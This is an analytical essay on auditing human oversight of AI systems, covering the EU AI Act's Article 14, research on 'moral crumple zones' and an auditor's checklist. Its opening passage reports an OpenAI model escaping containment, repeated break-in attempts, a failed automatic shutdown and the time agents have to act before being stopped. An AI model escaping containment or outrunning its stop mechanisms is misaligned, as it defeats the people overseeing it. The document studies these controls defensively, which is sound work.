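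OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers, a precaution NFU Mutual also asks for with unattended spark-erosion machines. The repeated break-in attempts are a useful test, but failed attempts show only that those models found no way out in the time they had. A stronger model still in training might find one.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed on 20 September and someone had to stop the run by hand. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the same assumption as the earlier examples, that an agent acts once every five seconds.

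| Step on 20 September | Time taken | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raised an alert | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 180 |
| A person acknowledged it | 3 minutes | 36 |
| Someone stopped the run | About 2.5 hours | About 1,800 |

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, which leaves time for seven more actions. The system acts on the computers that generate the models' output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. If the system itself breaks down, the output stops as well, just as a loss of pressure in the nitrogen-filled tube of a machine tool's fire system sets off the extinguisher. The delay arises because the computers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI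 is working to reduce it to zero.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to halt, so they exclude the time spent detecting a problem and deciding what to do. Those steps took nearly all of the time on 20 September. OpenAI's August targets gave the company 30 minutes to raise an alert after its monitoring surfaced a concern, and gave staff another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm or pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the output would stop after 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the agent would take 720 actions before the order and seven after it.

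An automatic stop requires no human decision, so it could be much faster if it works. OpenAI could test this by staging a harmless escape and measuring the time from the agent's first outside connection to the last action taken by the agent or any program it had started on another computer.

The August monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored, so replacing a person with automatic checks takes substantial resources here too.

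The ban on internet access applies to training. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff use a new model for their daily work, and it can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before allowing this and continues to monitor it. By default, staff who use its coding agent, Codex, must also run an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them for a decision, so a person again does part of the checking.

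## Auditing a claim that a human oversees the system

A company that keeps a person beside its AI system may have to convince a regulator, a customer or a court that the person oversees it. The European Union has a detailed rule on human oversight. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in automated decisions, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes their requirements as less specific.

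### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, applies only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applicants, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers. A lathe following a stored program falls outside the article, and a coding agent doing ordinary software work probably does too.

Nobody has to comply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The wording seems unchanged, since the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to it.

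Paragraph 1 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

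Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A tester could observe most of these abilities directly.

| The overseer must be able to | A tester could |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Plant a fault and see whether the overseer notices |
| (b) Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Show the overseer a wrong recommendation, which tests awareness only indirectly |
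| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Show outputs with a known meaning and ask for an explanation |
| (d) Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Have the overseer reject an output and check that the decision changes |
| (e) Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Press stop during a run and look for anything still running |

Clause (e) is the easiest to test and clause (b) the hardest, because a person can be fully aware of a bias and still have it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard clause (b) will be to enforce and criticize the Act for concentrating on providers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. For example, a provider might pass every test in the table with a rested volunteer in a quiet room, and a deployer might then give the job to someone watching twelve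 screens.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An auditor should check that the two people work separately, because the file will contain two signatures whether or not they do. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always copies it, 10% do.

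AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14. But a company can follow guidance on how to arrange oversight without finding out whether its own overseer catches problems. Article 14 does not explicitly require a trial with real overseers, though it is hard to see how else a provider could show that people can oversee the system "effectively".

### How an overseer can make a bad system acceptable

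Some critics think requiring a human overseer can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green's first objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving that person real discretion may not help. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule algorithms, but often to detain defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. None of the documents defines "meaningful" oversight.

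The second objection follows from the first. Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm, and critics point out that it makes mistakes. If the agency promises that a person will review each decision, the criticism becomes much less persuasive. But if the reviewer then corrects few of the mistakes, the public is worse off than it would have been without the promise, because the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or abandon it.

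Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court's concerns about its accuracy remain.

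He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it, testing first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council does for surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The agency would keep monitoring its overseers afterwards.

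Most of Green's evidence concerns officials who receive a recommendation about one person at a time, so it doesn't show how well someone can stop a runaway agent. Not all of it is negative, since he cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His claim that oversight rules help bad systems spread rests on examples, and nobody can observe how many agencies would have dropped an algorithm without such a rule. Still, a machine shop that leaves out a sensor because "there's always someone in" is making the mistake he describes.

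### Blaming the nearest person

An overseer who can't prevent an accident may still get the blame for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, misled by their readings, thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the gauge the operators used instead gave them wrong information. The control room also had no indicator for another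 set of valves, which someone had left closed after a test two days earlier.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot handed over control, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the wings stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft crashed four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

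Elish notes that the Uber test car in the Tempe crash was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. With that braking on, the car would probably have stopped before it hit Elaine Herzberg. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technician had no way to detect the fault, and because investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first one. Four cases can't show how common moral crumple zones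 are, but they suggest that the operators most exposed to blame are those who had some control and too little information to use it well.

### What a person can add without catching faults

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching faults is only one reason to have a person there, since a named person can also be held responsible. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society for what it does. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it.

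An organisation that wants accountability should name the person who chose the arrangement and had the power to change it, as well as whoever was on shift. A night attendant can explain why they ignored an alarm, but only a manager can explain why the shop gave one attendant twelve machines.

People can also use judgement when a rule doesn't fit. Suppose an automated system cuts off someone's benefits for missing an appointment, and a caseworker learns that the claimant was in hospital. Testing on ordinary cases would not measure what the caseworker adds. Green accepts this argument. He would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. He would let a trustworthy algorithm make most of the decisions that need little discretion.

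A third purpose is to hear appeals. Green found that 12 of 19 policies restricting automated decisions explicitly give people a right to human intervention after a decision. He doubts that this right protects many people, because those already harmed must seek the intervention themselves, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

An appeals office can help some people and still leave most wrong decisions in place. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications and 500 of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants appeals, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those cases, 40 people get what they were due and the other 460 don't. Closing the office would be a serious loss to those 40, but the agency can't cite the office as evidence that its decisions are accurate.

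### Six questions for an auditor

Article 14's list leaves out some things an auditor needs to know, such as whether the overseer is too busy or too afraid to press stop. Six questions cover these as well. Following Green, the burden of proof should fall on the organisation that claims to have an overseer, so a question it can't answer counts as unknown, not as a pass.

1. What is the person for? The auditor needs a written duty that names the harms to prevent, the machines or agents covered, the hours, and the action expected for each harm, much as US rules do for attending a truck of explosives. It should list accountability and appeals separately, because they need different tests. A rota shows only that the organisation gave someone a shift, and a job title shows even less.

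2. Which faults reach them? For each fault that has happened or plausibly could, the organisation should be able to name the sign or instrument that would reveal it. The auditor can then trigger a harmless version and see whether the sign appears where the person works. A wall of screens isn't good evidence, as Three Mile Island showed, and neither is a complete log that nobody has time to read.

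3. Can they act in time? Good evidence comes from unannounced trials, including some at the busiest hour, timed from the start of the fault to the end of its effects. The auditor compares the slowest results with the time the fault allows. A written target of five minutes is a hope until somebody has timed it, and an average can hide the waits that matter.

4. Do they catch planted faults? The results should include the number of tests, the false alarms, and what the automatic checks would have caught anyway. A signed log doesn't count, because someone can fill in eight hourly boxes at 6 a.m. A training certificate or a high approval rate doesn't count either.

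5. May they stop the system without penalty? The auditor should ask for every stop in the past year, including the needless ones, and find out what happened to the people who made them. It also helps to interview overseers without their managers. A year with no needless stops is a warning sign, since anyone cautious enough to stop most real faults will occasionally stop something harmless. A stop button proves only that stopping is technically possible. At Three Mile Island, a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers chose not to shut the reactor down.

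6. What happens if they are absent? In a harmless test, the auditor can leave an alarm unanswered and see whether the system pauses, calls someone else or carries on. The planted-fault results also show which faults only the person stopped. A rota without gaps is no help, because it can't show what would happen during one.

The auditor needs planted faults to answer the last question, because comparing ordinary nights with and without the person would reveal only an enormous difference. If a serious fault that the machine can't detect occurs on one night in 20, a shop should expect only two in 40 attended nights and two in 40 unattended ones.

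If the person's role is to hear appeals, an auditor needs other evidence, such as how many people appealed, how long they waited, how many decisions the reviewer reversed, and whether an independent check confirms the outcomes. A complaints address on a website would not be enough.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders check their claims from inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The aim is to narrow the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of outside evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace.

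Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access and compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the company can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

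The financial terms also give METR some independence. Anthropic pays it no fee, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and relies on funding from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its social ties to AI company employees would disqualify a financial auditor, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The essay appeared in September, before METR had published anything under the new arrangement, so METR's later reports are a partial test of the argument.

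The first two came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the main one. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

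METR was willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had also read the private version of the risk report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed this with less certainty, and METR calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. An outsider without access to the private version could not have found this discrepancy.

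Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Even narrow redaction categories can evidently cover most of the important evidence. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

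When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that the removed information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report, and White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A bank examiner works for a public authority that can see everything the examiner sees, but no public body that asked has seen the evidence in this case. The arrangement therefore also falls short of the democratic review that Green wants.

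OpenAI has not gone as far. It signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Access also can't make up for a lack of good tests. Cotra (2026), who works for METR but was giving her own views, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. The claim that a particular person can stop a particular agent is much narrower, and an auditor can already test it by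 planting a fault and timing the person's response.

### The audit applied to three arrangements

The first column of answers describes the assumed workshop, which has twelve machines and one attendant. The second uses Anthropic's study of permission prompts, and the third covers METR's work at Anthropic as of October 2026.

| Question | Night attendant, 12 machines | Programmer approving an agent's commands | METR staff inside Anthropic |
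|---|---|---|---|
| What are they for? | Restarting stopped machines. Any duty to catch faults is unknown until the shop writes it down | Blocking commands that are dangerous or that they didn't intend | Checking the company's risk claims and safety practices, and publishing the results |
| Which faults reach them? | Stops and alarms, but not a wrong tool offset unless they measure the parts | Those that the text of the prompt reveals | Those they can find with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk team. What they can't see is unknown |
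| Can they act in time? | Yes, if the machine can wait an average of 39.5 minutes. No, for a fire | Yes, for a command that waits for approval. No, for one that runs automatically | Not for a running agent, since their reports take weeks |
| Do they catch planted faults? | Unknown | Testers blocked 13.6%. The rate for any particular programmer is unknown | Unknown |
| May they stop the system without penalty? | Unknown | Unknown, and likely to vary by employer | They may publish criticism without a veto. Whether they could halt anything is unknown |
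| What happens if they are absent? | Stopped machines wait until morning. The effect on scrap and damage is unknown | The agent waits, or a classifier decides. With the classifier, six more of 1,053 dangerous commands would get through | The public would have only Anthropic's account. The effect on Anthropic's decisions is unknown |

The attendant may be worth the wage for restarting machines, but the shop has no evidence yet that this person oversees the cutting. Planted-fault tests could provide some within a few weeks. Answering the fifth question would take longer, because the shop has to see what managers do after someone stops a good job by mistake.

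The programmer usually has enough time to review a command, because it waits for approval. The greater risk is that they won't notice a problem, and the employer can measure this by changing the text of a few prompts, as Anthropic did. The employer should also decide in advance who is responsible for a dangerous command that the programmer approved as the two-hundredth prompt of the day. If the answer is always the programmer, the company has made them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

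METR's staff oversee the company more than they oversee its agents, so a low score on the third question doesn't mean they failed. They found the gap between the private and public risk reports, which suggests that they read closely. But one success can't show how much they miss, and the search for falsified records at OpenAI had missed a known case.

To test METR's review, Anthropic could agree with a third party to plant a few false figures in the internal data that METR examines, and reveal them before METR publishes. The third party would need to choose the figures, because Anthropic could choose ones that are easy to spot. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.
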